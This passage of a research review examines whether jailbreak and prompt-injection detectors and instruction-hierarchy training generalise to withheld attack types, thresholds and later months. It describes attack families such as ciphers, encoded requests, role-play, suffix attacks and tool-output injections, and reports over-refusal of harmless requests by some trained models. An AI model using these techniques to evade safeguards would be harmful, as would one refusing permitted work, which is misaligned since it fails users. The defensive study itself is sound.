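A feature whose weight falls from 10 to 3 when one dataset is left out has a retention of 0.3. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was 0.5 or less. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features, 14 were shortcuts on Llama and 22 on Gemma. The cut-off is arbitrary, and raising it from 0.3 to 0.7 increases the Llama share from 14% to 56%.

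Six of the 14 shortcuts on Llama were active much more often on attacks than on harmless prompts, so they are easy to mistake for real signs of an attack and would have passed a simple check. One of the six kept only 3% of its weight when a single dataset was left out.

Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. Deleting all 14 features changed the average AUC by 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Datasets with only one label explain at most part of the gap, since accuracy on five datasets that mix attacks and harmless prompts was still 12.5 points lower when the dataset was withheld.

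Fomin then tried seven ways to close the gap:

- Penalising features that reveal the dataset raised accuracy by 0.4 points, but the results varied between training runs.
- Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset lowered accuracy by 1.75 points. Removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing.
- Four schemes for rebalancing the datasets, attack categories or labels changed accuracy by between −1.0 and 0 points.
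- Setting the shortcut features to zero on Gemma raised accuracy by 0.7 points.

None of these fixes comes close to what is needed. In the test of the 16 directions, accuracy rose by 21.4 points on one dataset of injected emails but fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent, which suggests that the information identifying a dataset overlaps with the information identifying an attack. For instance, output from a software tool marks a prompt as coming from InjecAgent, but real injections also arrive in such output. Removing that information would therefore also remove some of what a detector uses to recognize attacks. Fomin regards the overlap as likely but not proven, and tuned the fixes only moderately, so a better method may exist.

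### A new dataset is not always a new attack type

Withholding a dataset doesn't necessarily test a detector on new types of attack, because the dataset may contain familiar attacks in an unfamiliar format. When an attack type is withheld, its prompts may otherwise look just like the training prompts. Akhi's three types came from the same generator as the training data, so that test mostly isolates the effect of attack type. Fomin's Mosscap test changes both the dataset and the attack type, because no other large dataset in the collection covers password extraction.

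Fomin tried to separate the two by also withholding whole categories. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the Llama probe.

| Prompts tested | Only their dataset withheld | Whole category withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 71.1 | 44.6 |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8 | 69.8 |
| Indirect prompt injections | 62.3 | 61.6 |
| Harmless prompts | 94.2 | 90.5 |

For jailbreaks and injections, withholding the whole category instead of one dataset lowered the score by only about a point. This does not show that new attack types are easy for a detector that can handle new datasets. The jailbreak category has only two datasets, one mostly role-play and the other prompts in many languages. A probe trained on one probably learns little about the other, so each may already have been a new type when only its dataset was withheld. Withholding both datasets of plain harmful requests lowered the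 score much more because the two closely resemble each other, but such requests are not an attack type.

Category labels therefore don't reliably show how new a test is to the detector. A better design, which none of the studies here quite follows, would take several datasets that contain the same narrow attack type, withhold one from training, and then withhold them all. The first result would show how much a new format reduces detection, and the difference between the two results would show how much a new attack type reduces it further.

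### A detector that caught almost every withheld attack

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, from October 2026, found almost no drop on withheld attack families. Its detector, AdvGuard, looks for attempts to extract the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer gives an assistant. AdvGuard caught 99.90% of attacks in one withheld family and 100% in the other three, an average of 99.98%, and raised no false alarms.

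Unlike most detectors, AdvGuard examines groups of queries as well as single ones. It links each query to the most similar earlier query in the session, if the two are similar enough, and adds up the strength of the links in each connected group. An outlier test then selects groups with an unusually large total. A small neural network classifies each selected group as an attack or not, using the strength and pattern of the links but not the words of the queries.

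This design makes it much easier to generalise to new attack families. The four attacks find their queries in different ways, including paraphrasing, automated search and random mutation, but they all produce long runs of related queries. A withheld family has new wording but the same repetition, and the network uses the repetition rather than the wording. What AdvGuard learns is therefore useful beyond the attacks in its training data if an attacker has to send dozens of variations on one question.

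But the families are probably too alike to show how AdvGuard would handle a very different attack. An experiment with the separate stages supports this. The stage that reads single queries caught 69% of attacks, and adding the outlier test raised this to 100% on all three sets of conversations. The outlier test doesn't train on any attacks, so if it can still find them, withholding one family from the neural network makes little difference to the system.

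A harder test would use attacks without this repetition, either because they need only a few queries or because their queries have little in common. The researchers acknowledge that very short sessions and highly varied queries may escape AdvGuard, which needs 30 linked queries to begin its group analysis. They also used the same pool of harmless prompts for training and testing, so the absence of false alarms doesn't show how often AdvGuard would flag harmless prompts from unfamiliar users. In another test, with mixed attacks hidden in real chatbot conversations, AdvGuard flagged 3.40% of the harmless queries.

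### A detector built without any jailbreaks

Developers could avoid choosing which attacks to withhold by training on none of them. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, from June 2026, describes a detector called MTK that takes this approach. Its reference points are 800 harmless prompts and 800 plain harmful requests, with no jailbreaks.

At each layer of the model, MTK ranks all 1,600 reference prompts by how close their activations are to those of the new prompt. It finds the ten nearest harmless prompts and averages their ranks. If they are the ten nearest prompts overall, their ranks are 1 to 10 and the average is 5.5. If three harmful requests are closer than any of them, the average is 8.5. The averages for all the layers form a trajectory. MTK compares this trajectory with those of harmless prompts, using a standard method for finding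 outliers, and flags the new prompt if its trajectory is unusual. The idea is that a jailbreak looks harmful in some layers and harmless in others.

MTK, which was never trained on jailbreaks, had a mean AUC of 0.940 across ten attack types and four models, and it had the highest AUC in 31 of the 40 combinations of attack and model. In one test on Llama-2, with the threshold set to flag 5% of ordinary harmless prompts, it caught 95% of the jailbreaks.

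*Beyond AUROC*, from November 2026, re-examined the released detector and found serious problems with its threshold. The researchers set the threshold on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, aiming to flag about 5% of harmless prompts. They then ran the detector on harmless prompts that real users had written. The next table gives the results, in per cent except for the AUC. SAA is an attack that adds a template and a string of characters to the request.

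| Model | Real users' harmless prompts flagged | Attacks caught after resetting the threshold | AUC for SAA | SAA caught after resetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 23.6 | 57.0 | 0.942 | 11.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.6 | 74.2 | 0.918 | 0.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.2 | 60.8 | 0.981 | 100.0 |
| Vicuna-7B | 25.2 | 55.4 | 0.850 | 2.6 |

The false-alarm rate was two to five times the target. MTK's reference prompts include 300 from Dolly, so MTK scores other Dolly prompts as especially normal, and a threshold set on them flags too many harmless prompts from other sources. This is much the same mistake as testing a detector on familiar datasets, except that here the familiar prompts are the harmless ones.

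Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brought the false alarm rate back to about 5%, but it also greatly reduced the share of attacks caught. On Llama-2, the average fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. On Llama-3, MTK caught one SAA prompt in 500, despite an AUC of 0.918.

A detector can have a high AUC and still catch almost no attacks at a given threshold. Suppose every attack scores higher than 92 of 100 harmless prompts but lower than the other eight. The AUC is 0.92, yet a threshold that flags only five harmless prompts catches no attacks. The results for SAA on Llama-2 were close to this. Loosening the threshold raised the false alarm rate from 5.4% to 7.6% and the share of SAA prompts caught from 11.4% to 100%.

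The single request shared by all the released SAA prompts does not explain these failures, because MTK still caught only 11.2% on Llama-2, 0.7% on Llama-3 and 1.8% on Vicuna when the prompts used 850 different requests. Without the added string, it caught 93.5% and 96.9% on the two Llama models, so the string evidently kept MTK from detecting requests it could otherwise recognise. On Vicuna it caught only 6.7% even without the string, so something else was wrong there.

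Adding examples again solved one problem but created others. When the researchers replaced 200 of MTK's harmful reference prompts with SAA-style ones, detection of SAA on Llama-3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other eleven attack types fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of SAA and cut average detection of the others from 47.2% to 9.5%. A developer who patches a detector against a new attack therefore has to retest it on all the old ones.

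Results also depended heavily on the random choice of reference prompts. With different draws from the same sources, detection of SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. *Beyond AUROC* compared 50 random seeds and found that those used in the released version gave the best average AUC on three models and the second best on the fourth. The paper draws no conclusion about why. If someone chose the seeds based on their results, the attacks were no longer strictly held out.

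### Thresholds and confidence under new attacks

A false-alarm rate of 5% is too high for most products, since a million harmless prompts a day would produce 50,000 false alarms. *Beyond AUROC* therefore also tested a limit of 1%, which is still twenty times the refusal rate that Anthropic reported for its two-stage system on real traffic. At the 1% limit, none of the four kinds of detector that read a model's internal activity caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average on any of the four models, although the same models and detectors had mean AUCs of up to 0.962.

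In Fomin's results, the best threshold on the probe's 0-to-1 scale ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 depending on which dataset was withheld, so it is hard to choose one threshold for every kind of attack. A developer needs labelled examples from the new dataset to find the best value, and these are not available before the attack appears.

Akinrele and Gowda (2026) compared several kinds of detector in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* and found that none was best in every test. Large neural text classifiers did best overall, but a much simpler model based on word patterns was competitive on a test set with difficult harmless prompts.

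In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested how detectors perform on other kinds of prompt when a developer sets a threshold once and doesn't adjust it. The study set the threshold of three released detectors, one from ProtectAI and two versions of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2, to flag 1% of harmless prompts in a standard dataset. At those thresholds, the detectors missed between 1% and 14% of jailbreaks. They missed 69%, 69% and 97% of attacks in which an instruction inside a document changed how the assistant should respond without asking for anything harmful. ProtectAI's detector also flagged 39.7% of the harmless documents.

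When the detectors missed an attack, their confidence that the prompt was harmless was on average at least 99%. This is largely because the thresholds were low, between 0.004 and 0.028. A missed attack must score below the threshold, so the confidence had to be at least about 97%. It was just as high on the standard dataset, so unfamiliar attacks were not the cause.

The average score over all the attacks, including those caught, is more informative. The larger Prompt-Guard-2 gave documents containing scams or misinformation an average attack probability of 9%, although all of them were attacks. Sending doubtful prompts to a slower detector or a person won't catch attacks to which the first detector gives a low probability.

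A standard calibration check would have missed the problem. A detector is calibrated if its probabilities match how often attacks occur, so that about 10% of the prompts it scores at 0.1 are attacks. The usual calibration error averages the mismatch over all prompts. It was 0.062 for these documents, which looks good, but 0.907 on the attacks alone. The test had 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents, so a useless detector that scored every document zero would have had an overall error of about 0.07.

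Biswas ran the injections on two open models with no other defence, and about two in five worked. The attacks that ProtectAI's detector and the larger Prompt-Guard-2 missed succeeded about as often as the ones they caught, so the missed attacks were not just weak ones that a detector could safely ignore.

Sometimes a detector can distinguish attacks from harmless text, but its threshold is wrong. Biswas also used a general language model as a detector, asking it whether each prompt contained an injection. On the hidden instructions that the other detectors mostly missed, its AUC was 0.909, but with the old threshold it missed 80.5% of them. It flagged only 0.1% of the harmless documents, although the threshold was meant to allow 1%. A developer could have seen from the harmless documents that the threshold was too strict and loosened it without any examples of the new attack.

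## Assistants trained on some attack types and tested on others

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (April 2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an assistant to resist several attack types and left others out of its training to see whether the resistance would carry over. They argue that many attacks work because a model gives an instruction the same weight whether it comes from the developer, the user or a web page. They compare this to a computer on which every program has full control of the machine. Operating systems solved that problem by giving programs different privileges, and the researchers wanted to train something similar into a language model.

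### Ranking the messages

Their ranking puts the application developer's system message first, the user's messages second, the model's own earlier outputs third, and the results of tools such as web search last.

Not every lower-ranked instruction is an attack. If the system message tells the model to act as a car salesman and the user asks for an answer in Spanish, the model should comply, because the request fits the developer's purpose. If the user tells it to become a gardening assistant or to sell a car for a dollar, it should ignore the instruction, or refuse if there is nothing else to answer. Wallace and colleagues also want it to decline unrelated requests, such as explaining a physics equation, so a model that follows the ranking perfectly will refuse some harmless questions.

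To teach the assistant when to comply, the researchers had a language model write compound requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split them into pieces. They put the pieces in different messages and trained the assistant to respond as if the whole request were in the system message.

To teach it when not to comply, they mostly trained it to give the answer it would have given without seeing the attack. The examples covered four kinds of attack:

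- Users of open-ended assistants try to break a rule in the system message. A language model wrote both the rules and the attacks.
- Instructions appear in text that the assistant should only process, for example by translating it. To get correct answers, the researchers warned the model to treat such instructions as data and discarded the cases where the attack worked anyway. They then trained on the rest without the warning.
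- Instructions appear in search results. An attacker model learned to write these by trial and error, with a reward for confusing the assistant.
- Users try to make the assistant reveal its system message. The researchers also included harmless questions about it, such as whether the assistant has a web browser, so that the model would still answer those.

They withheld three types, which were not equally new to the model.

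| Withheld type | Most similar training data | Source of the test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Attempts to break a rule in the system message | A public jailbreak website and jailbreaks known to work on ChatGPT |
| Extracting a password from the system message | Attempts to reveal the system message | Two online games in which players try to extract a password |
| Injections through tools other than the browser | Injections in search results | New examples from the attacker model |

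The tool injections were probably the easiest test. An attacker model had written both these and the training injections, so they differed mainly in where the text arrived.

### What carried over

Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples together with ordinary data for general abilities. Their baseline was a similar model trained only on the ordinary data. The two models did about equally well on tests of general ability.

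Resistance improved on every attack test. The largest gain on the main tests was 63%, for attempts to make the model reveal its system message. On the withheld types, the largest gain was 34%, and resistance to jailbreaks rose by over 30%. These figures are presumably percentage points, since most of the tests measure how often the model resists. Describing the ranking in the system message of an untrained model worked much less well.

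The trained model followed harmless instructions almost as well as the baseline on most tests, but it did worse on harmless questions about the system message and on harmless requests inside jailbreak prompts. The second result makes the jailbreak gain harder to interpret. The judge, GPT-4, counted a refusal as a success on harmful jailbreaks, so a model that refused anything resembling a jailbreak would do better on the harmful prompts and worse on the harmless ones, as the trained model did. Some of the gain therefore probably came from recognising the style of a jailbreak, although the researchers don't expect noticeable harm in ordinary use.

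According to the paper's appendix, both jailbreak tests put the attack in the system message, which has the highest rank, so the ranking gave the model no reason to ignore it. If the appendix is correct, the model must have learned something besides the ranking, perhaps a general tendency to resist text that looks like an attack.

### Training with and without the withheld type

Comparing the model with the baseline, which had none of the hierarchy examples, can show that those examples helped against jailbreaks, but not how much protection the model lost by having no jailbreak examples. Measuring that loss requires a third copy of the same model, trained with jailbreak examples. The figures below are invented.

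| Attack examples in training | Jailbreaks resisted (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| All types except jailbreaks | 80 |
| All types including jailbreaks | 95 |

OpenAI's experiment compared the equivalent of the first two rows, a gain of 30 points. The third row shows that preparing for jailbreaks would have gained 45 points, so two-thirds of the possible protection carried over. If the third copy had resisted only 81%, almost all of the protection would have carried over, and the developer could have skipped the jailbreak examples.

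The second and third copies need the same number of training examples, because otherwise the third could do better just from having more training. The developer can add the jailbreak examples and remove an equal number of others. All the copies also need a similar over-refusal rate. A result for jailbreaks is weak evidence about password extraction, so the developer has to repeat the comparison for each attack type. That takes a lot of compute for a large assistant, though it is easy for a detector. Akhi's test with 24 added examples of withheld attacks was a small version of this comparison.

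### Teaching the rules themselves

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (December 2024) presents a second approach, which relies less on showing the model examples of attacks. It teaches the model the text of the rules and trains it to reason about them before answering, whereas ordinary safety training shows a model many good answers and leaves it to infer the rules. OpenAI used this method for its o-series models, which write out their reasoning before they respond.

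The developers first train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data. They then give it prompts from various safety categories together with the relevant rules, and collect its reasoning and answers. A grading model that is also given the rules filters out poor examples. The developers remove the rules from the prompts and train the reasoning model on the remaining examples, so that it has to recall the rules unaided. Wallace and colleagues similarly removed the warning about instructions in the text. Finally, the grading model scores new answers, and the developers use reinforcement learning to train the assistant to get higher scores.

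This could help with unfamiliar disguises, because the rules concern what a user is asking for, regardless of how the request looks. In OpenAI's example, the request is written in a simple letter-substitution code and tells the model not to show the decoded text. The o1 model decodes the request in its reasoning, identifies it as a trick, finds the rule that applies and refuses.

One successful example doesn't give a failure rate. The announcement reports "strong generalization to out-of-distribution safety scenarios", meaning situations unlike those in training, but gives no separate figures for encoded or non-English prompts. OpenAI's release card for o1 makes a narrower claim, crediting the method with leading results on some tests of "known jailbreaks".

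Some independent evidence suggests that models can often recognise unfamiliar attacks but don't do so reliably. *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge* sampled several responses to each unfamiliar jailbreak from models with ordinary refusal training. Results improved greatly as the number of responses grew, which the paper interprets as a sign that the models had enough safety knowledge but used it inconsistently. Some of this improvement is to be expected, since more responses mean more chances of at least one refusal. Still, *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* reports that training models to reason from written guidelines made them significantly more robust to unfamiliar attacks, which fits OpenAI's account.

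For other languages, the best recent figures come from *How I Aligned Your Model* (October 2026), which tested open models on harmful requests in English, in translation, and in versions adapted to local settings, with results for 59 languages. On one set of 500 requests, Qwen3.5 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS had attack success rates near or below 1% in all three forms. But GPT-OSS-20B also refused 32% to 45% of harmless requests that matched the harmful ones. Qwen3.5-27B had a low attack success rate on HarmBench without refusing harmless requests at such a high rate. More permissive models remained easier to attack outside English.

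The local versions were harder for some models and easier for others. Among four leading models, adapting the requests raised the success rate for Apertus-8B in all eight example languages and lowered it in most of them for the other three. A developer therefore can't estimate results in other languages by adding a fixed amount to the English result. The models' safety training may also have included some of these languages, so the results don't isolate how well safety carries over to languages that training didn't cover.

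### What "unseen" can mean

An attack type can be missing from one training set, from all of a model's safety training, or from all of its training data, including pretraining. Wallace and colleagues withheld jailbreaks from the hierarchy examples, which guarantees only that jailbreaks were missing from that set. A model may resist a withheld jailbreak because the pretraining text included descriptions of it.

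Pretraining can also create the weakness. Pretraining data is larger and more varied than safety data, so a model learns abilities that its safety training doesn't cover. *Jailbroken* (2023) calls this mismatched generalisation. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, for example, had learned to follow instructions written in a common text encoding. Their safety training probably contained no harmful requests in that form, and they answered some that they would have refused in plain English. A model that had never seen the encoding couldn't have understood the requests.

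Training a model on encoded text makes encoded attacks possible, but training it on descriptions of those attacks may help it recognise them. A developer usually can't separate the two effects, because retraining a large model without either kind of text would cost too much.

The with-and-without comparison partly avoids this problem because all the copies have the same pretraining, so any difference between them comes from the later examples. But the comparison only measures what those examples add for a model that has already read about the attack. If the copy without jailbreak examples does nearly as well as the copy with them, that may be because jailbreaks are well documented, so the result may not apply to a new attack that nobody has written about yet.

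### Training on simulated jailbreaks

*Steering Beyond the Support* (ICML 2026) describes a defence that, like the detector MTK, is trained without jailbreaks. The defence is a small component that adjusts a model's activations while the model is running.

Training alternates between two steps. The first step takes the model's activations on harmful requests it refuses and, without using any real jailbreak prompts, finds directions that would move them towards the state of a jailbroken model. The second step trains the component to push these simulated states back towards refusal while leaving activations on harmless prompts alone. The simulated attacks then have to become more varied to get past the component.

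The researchers tested the defence on three models against six classical families of jailbreak, and attack success rates were mostly below 5%. They found that the simulated states covered more of the range of real jailbreak activations as training went on, which would help explain the low success rates.

None of the six families appeared in training, a stricter condition than OpenAI's test met. But the attacks are well known, and the researchers could have had them in mind when they designed the simulation. The method also assumes that future jailbreaks will resemble something that can be reached from an ordinary refused request. That is plausible for a role-play story wrapped around a harmful question, but less clear for a long conversation in which no single message looks harmful.

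### How the withheld type decides the result

The strongest objection to such low figures comes from *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, a 2024 paper from the company Scale AI by Li, Han and colleagues. They found that defences with single-digit attack success rates against automated single-turn attacks had rates above 70% against people conversing over several turns. They urge caution in comparing the two figures, because the people could use several turns and up to three of them worked on each request, for at most 30 minutes each. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of human skill from that of longer conversations.

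Li and colleagues' results show that the choice of withheld attack type can reverse a ranking of defences. They included only defences that nobody had optimised against a particular attack, so every attack was unfamiliar in that sense. Automated attacks had a 0% success rate against one defence, Cygnet, in its developers' own tests, but people broke it on 70.4% of requests. At least one of six automated attacks broke another defence, RR, on 8.3% of requests, and people broke it on 51.7%. A developer who withheld only automated attacks would have picked Cygnet, the weaker of the two against people.

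The same applies to the three attack types that OpenAI withheld from training in 2024. The results on them were encouraging, but withholding different types could have produced a much smaller gain from the same training. OpenAI's researchers also expected their models to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks.

### Hierarchy training in newer models

OpenAI returned to the problem in March 2026 with a new training set, described in *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses a four-level ranking, with developer messages between system and user messages. The tasks are deliberately simple, such as including a certain word or keeping a PIN secret, so that a short program can check whether the model obeyed the higher-ranked instruction.

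An attacker model without safeguards writes the lower-ranked message during training. It tests a message on the current version of the assistant and revises it based on the result, up to a fixed number of attempts. The attacks therefore get harder as the assistant improves. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini this way, and it became more resistant to all three sets of held-out attacks they tested: messages that impersonate the system, attacks from a separately trained model, and attacks collected from people.

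These attacks were new instances, but not necessarily new types. The researchers encouraged the training attacker to explore many strategies, and it could easily have tried impersonation by itself. A developer can exclude a type from a fixed training set by deleting every example of it, but if an attacker invents new attacks during training, the developer would also have to check everything it writes.

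The tests on unfamiliar tasks are more informative because many of them look quite different from the simple training tasks. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model followed the higher-ranked instruction or resisted the attack.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| User tries to get an answer from a maths tutor | 96 | 99 |
| Conflict between system and user | 84 | 95 |
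| Conflict between system and developer | 86 | 86 |
| Conflict between developer and user | 83 | 95 |
| OpenAI's own prompt injections | 44 | 100 |
| Public test CyberSecEval 2 | 88 | 91 |

The last two rows both include prompt injections. All the failures on OpenAI's own set disappeared, but only a quarter of those on the public test did. Results on conflicts between system and developer did not improve. A developer who tested on only one row could conclude that the same training had completely succeeded or that it had failed, depending on the row.

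Guo and colleagues left jailbreaks for harmful content out of the training tasks because a program can't grade the answers reliably. Training still reduced GPT-5-Mini's unsafe behaviour from 6.6% to 0.7% when the system message included a safety policy. But the model had presumably had a good deal of safety training already, so jailbreaks were probably not new to it.

In their closest approach to a with-and-without comparison, they removed groups of tasks from training. The next table shows average scores in per cent. Higher is better in every column, including over-refusal, which measures how well the model handled harmless requests.

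| Training tasks | Robustness | Over-refusal tests | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four groups | 94.1 | 95.0 | 95.7 | 77.3 |
| Without harmless requests that look forbidden | 95.7 | 83.1 | 97.4 | 61.3 |
| Also without tasks that have a single rule | 92.4 | 89.9 | 95.7 | 75.1 |

The model trained without harmless lookalikes had the best robustness and safety scores and was the least helpful. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes over-refusal as the classic shortcut in this kind of training. Even with all four groups of tasks in training, the model's win rate against o1 on ordinary chat questions fell from 71% to 66%. The experiment removed types of task and averaged the results, so it doesn't show what the model would lose if one attack type were missing.

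*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking of instructions to five levels and gives more weight to more serious violations. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) trains only on English conflicts between system and user messages, then uses parts of four other benchmarks to measure how well the training carries over.

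Guo and colleagues also had 127 people attack the models, revising their attempts as they went, for a bounty that was usually $510 for each combination of model and task type. People succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original GPT-5-Mini and 11.7% against the trained version, although they made an average of 52 attempts per task against the trained version and 33 against the original. Adding a second model to check the answers reduced the success rate to 7.1%. These rates aren't comparable with Scale AI's, because the tasks came from the training set's own task types and success only meant breaking a simple rule. When the researchers trained an attacker model against the finished assistant, the attacker's success rate started low and kept climbing as its training continued.

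## Known attacks in new variants and in later months

The tests described so far treat an attack type as either familiar or new. Many real attacks are somewhere in between, because people alter jailbreaks that already work, and different ones become popular from month to month. A 2024 study tests defences on altered versions of attacks they were just exposed to, and a 2025 study trains a detector on jailbreaks from one month and tests it on those from the next nine.

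### Learning from a single example

People had broken even some of the best fixed defences within hours of release, so Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Rapid Response* that developers instead watch for new jailbreaks and block each kind soon after it appears. They built a benchmark to measure how well a defence can do this.

The benchmark has six attack types, which the paper calls strategies. The defence sees a few successful instances of each and updates itself. The tester then measures three things:

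- the attack success rate of new instances of the same types, with different harmful requests
- the attack success rate of a variant of each type that the defence has not seen
- the share of harmless prompts that the system refuses, using WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

| Attack type | What the defence saw | Unseen variant |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by another language model | Fluent rewrites | Rewrites with some words translated or misspelled |
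| Request nested in another task | Tables and computer programs | A paragraph of prose |
| Asking for a warning instead of a refusal | The basic request | The request plus an instruction on how to begin |
| Many examples of an assistant complying | A certain number of examples | More examples |
| Conversation that gradually approaches the subject | Plain text | Encoded text |
| Cipher | Two codes | A third code |

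Peng and colleagues compared five defences on three models, each with a detector screening its prompts. One defence trains the detector further on the new attacks. A second trains a simple classifier on numerical summaries of the prompts, and a third uses a language model to write text patterns that match the attacks. The fourth gives the detector the five most similar known attacks alongside each new prompt, and the fifth adds a reminder to the user's prompt meant to neutralise the attack. All five defences used between one and 25 examples of each attack type. They also used imitations of those examples with other harmful requests, which a language model generated in up to 1,000 attempts per type.

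Training the detector worked best. After one example of each type, it cut the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% on the familiar attacks and 93.6% on the unseen variants. If 1,000 attacks of each kind had worked before the update, about 4 familiar ones and 64 variants would still work afterwards. The text patterns also did well on familiar attacks, cutting the success rate more than 15-fold after one example. But, as one would expect from a defence that matches wording, they lost much more of their effect on the variants.

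When the researchers trained the detector on the single examples alone, the average attack success rate over both test sets was 12%. With the full number of imitations, it fell to about 1.3%.

All five defences increased refusals of harmless prompts, and training the detector increased them least. The detector's result is probably too favourable, because the harmless prompts used in training also came from WildChat. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the detector may have partly adapted to WildChat.

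The method depends on the developer recognising successful attacks afterwards. Peng and colleagues assume that a developer can't check answers while the assistant is writing them but can review them later, when there is time to use a slower model or a person. Their experiments treat a language model judge as always correct. Real judges make mistakes, but random mistakes would matter little here. Even at the 16.4% miss rate of the judge that Maple and colleagues selected, the chance of missing five successful attacks in a row would be about 1 in 8,000. But a judge that can't read a particular code might miss every answer written in it, leaving the developer with no example to learn from.

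### Why a variant is an easier test than a new type

Every variant in the benchmark belongs to one of six attack types that the defence has already seen. A detector that has learned to flag two ciphers has a good chance of catching a third, but catching it would be little evidence of how the detector would handle an attack type outside the six. The benchmark could easily have measured this by showing the defence five types and testing it on the sixth.

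A later study, *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026), happens to contain both comparisons. It describes a detector that the Chinese company Sangfor sells to protect its customers' assistants. The detector was updated six times in response to threats that had got past it. These were three jailbreak types and three harmful subjects that its training had not covered, such as help with gambling. The researchers tested every version on all six threats, including those it had not yet been updated for. For each jailbreak type, they also reproduced a published attack and kept it out of training. The table gives F1 scores.

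| Latest update | Classical Chinese | Published variant | Role-play | Published variant | Mathematical symbols | Published variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.7 | 74.8 | 84.1 | 82.2 | 58.0 | 71.5 |
| Classical Chinese | 96.7 | 94.0 | 86.8 | 85.5 | 57.4 | 78.2 |
| Three harmful subjects | 95.2 | 94.6 | 87.3 | 88.6 | 66.6 | 74.2 |
| Role-play | 96.4 | 93.1 | 98.4 | 98.0 | 68.7 | 77.3 |
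| Mathematical symbols | 96.2 | 94.0 | 97.9 | 97.1 | 97.0 | 92.4 |

Five updates for other threats raised the score on mathematical symbols from 58.0 to 68.7. The update for that type then raised it to 97.0 and raised the score on the published variant from 77.3 to 92.4. Protection therefore carried over well to a variant of the same type and much less well to a different type. The variants may have been partly familiar, because Sangfor's staff also look for new attacks in research papers.

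An F1 score doesn't show whether an update reduced missed attacks or false alarms. The original detector caught 97.4% of role-play attacks but also flagged 66.9% of harmless role-play. After the role-play update, it caught 97.7% of the attacks and flagged 1.7% of the harmless role-play, which made it far more usable even though it caught hardly any more attacks.

### Training on one month and testing on the next nine

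Researchers who study malicious software have long split their data by date, because a random split lets a detector train on programs newer than some of those it is tested on. In *Better Call Graphs* (2025), classifiers that identify types of malicious Android apps averaged 74.9% accuracy on a random split and 56.4% when trained on earlier apps and tested on later ones.

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, did the same for jailbreaks. Their dataset has 19,650 harmless prompts and about 3,900 jailbreaks from February to December 2023. They used the first month for training and the other nine for testing. Unlike a test that withholds attack types, such as Akhi's, a split by date doesn't require deciding where one attack type ends and another begins.

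The harmless prompts are real WildChat traffic with their original dates. Most of the jailbreaks are simulated traffic. About 3,000 came from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on them. The researchers recovered the vote counts from 188 archived copies of the site and drew ten jailbreaks for each day. On average, half the draws were weighted towards jailbreaks with the most votes, to represent novices, and half towards those gaining votes fastest, to represent experienced users. The other 900 or so came from dated posts on forums and prompt-sharing sites. Most of the jailbreaks were templates with a gap for the request, and the researchers filled each one with a different harmful request.

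The forum posts came from an existing dataset whose labels were too unreliable for training a detector, so the researchers removed duplicates and long explicit stories, read the remaining posts, and kept only jailbreaks that would work with any harmful request. To find jailbreaks in WildChat, they ran every prompt through the model Mistral and used an automated filter to flag harmful answers. They then read the roughly 1,200 prompts that had produced those answers and found 54 jailbreaks. Any jailbreak that failed against Mistral would have stayed among the harmless prompts.

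They compared a fixed detector, trained once on the first month, with two retrained every week. One of these two was trained on correct labels for all past prompts, which would normally be far too expensive to obtain. The other used self-training, in which the current detector labels the new week's prompts and the next version trains on those labels as if they were correct.

| Detector | Jailbreaks caught with 1% false alarms (%) | Jailbreaks caught with 0.1% false alarms (%) |
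|---|---|---|
| Fixed after the first month | 98.0 | 95.8 |
| Retrained weekly with correct labels | 99.8 | 99.7 |
| Retrained weekly with its own labels | 99.8 | 99.7 |

At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the fixed detector missed 4.2% of jailbreaks and the self-trained one missed 0.3%. The fixed detector also got worse over the nine months, with its miss rate rising from 0.2% to 5.5% in one analysis. The exact size of the decline is uncertain because the fixed detector's results varied by about two percentage points across ten training runs.

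Self-training depends on the accuracy of the first detector. When that detector was trained on only a week of labelled data, the self-trained version caught 97.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false alarm rate. A fixed detector trained on the same week caught slightly more, and the self-trained version would have caught 99.8% with correct labels. If the first detector makes too many mistakes, they probably carry over into later versions through the labels it produces.

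### Gradual change and wholly new techniques

Piet and colleagues conclude that self-training worked because jailbreaks changed slowly. The detector's confidence in its decisions fell gradually, so each week's version could still recognise most of the next week's attacks.

The way the researchers built the dataset probably makes the change look more gradual than it was. The 3,000 jailbreaks from the voting site use only 76 templates, an average of about 39 prompts each, and a template with many votes can keep reappearing for months. The later months therefore mix old attacks with new ones, and a detector can score well on those months partly because it was trained on the same templates. The dataset also leaves out multi-turn conversations, attacks written by algorithms, and jailbreaks that work for only one request. The researchers assume that attackers don't know about the detector or try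 to evade it.

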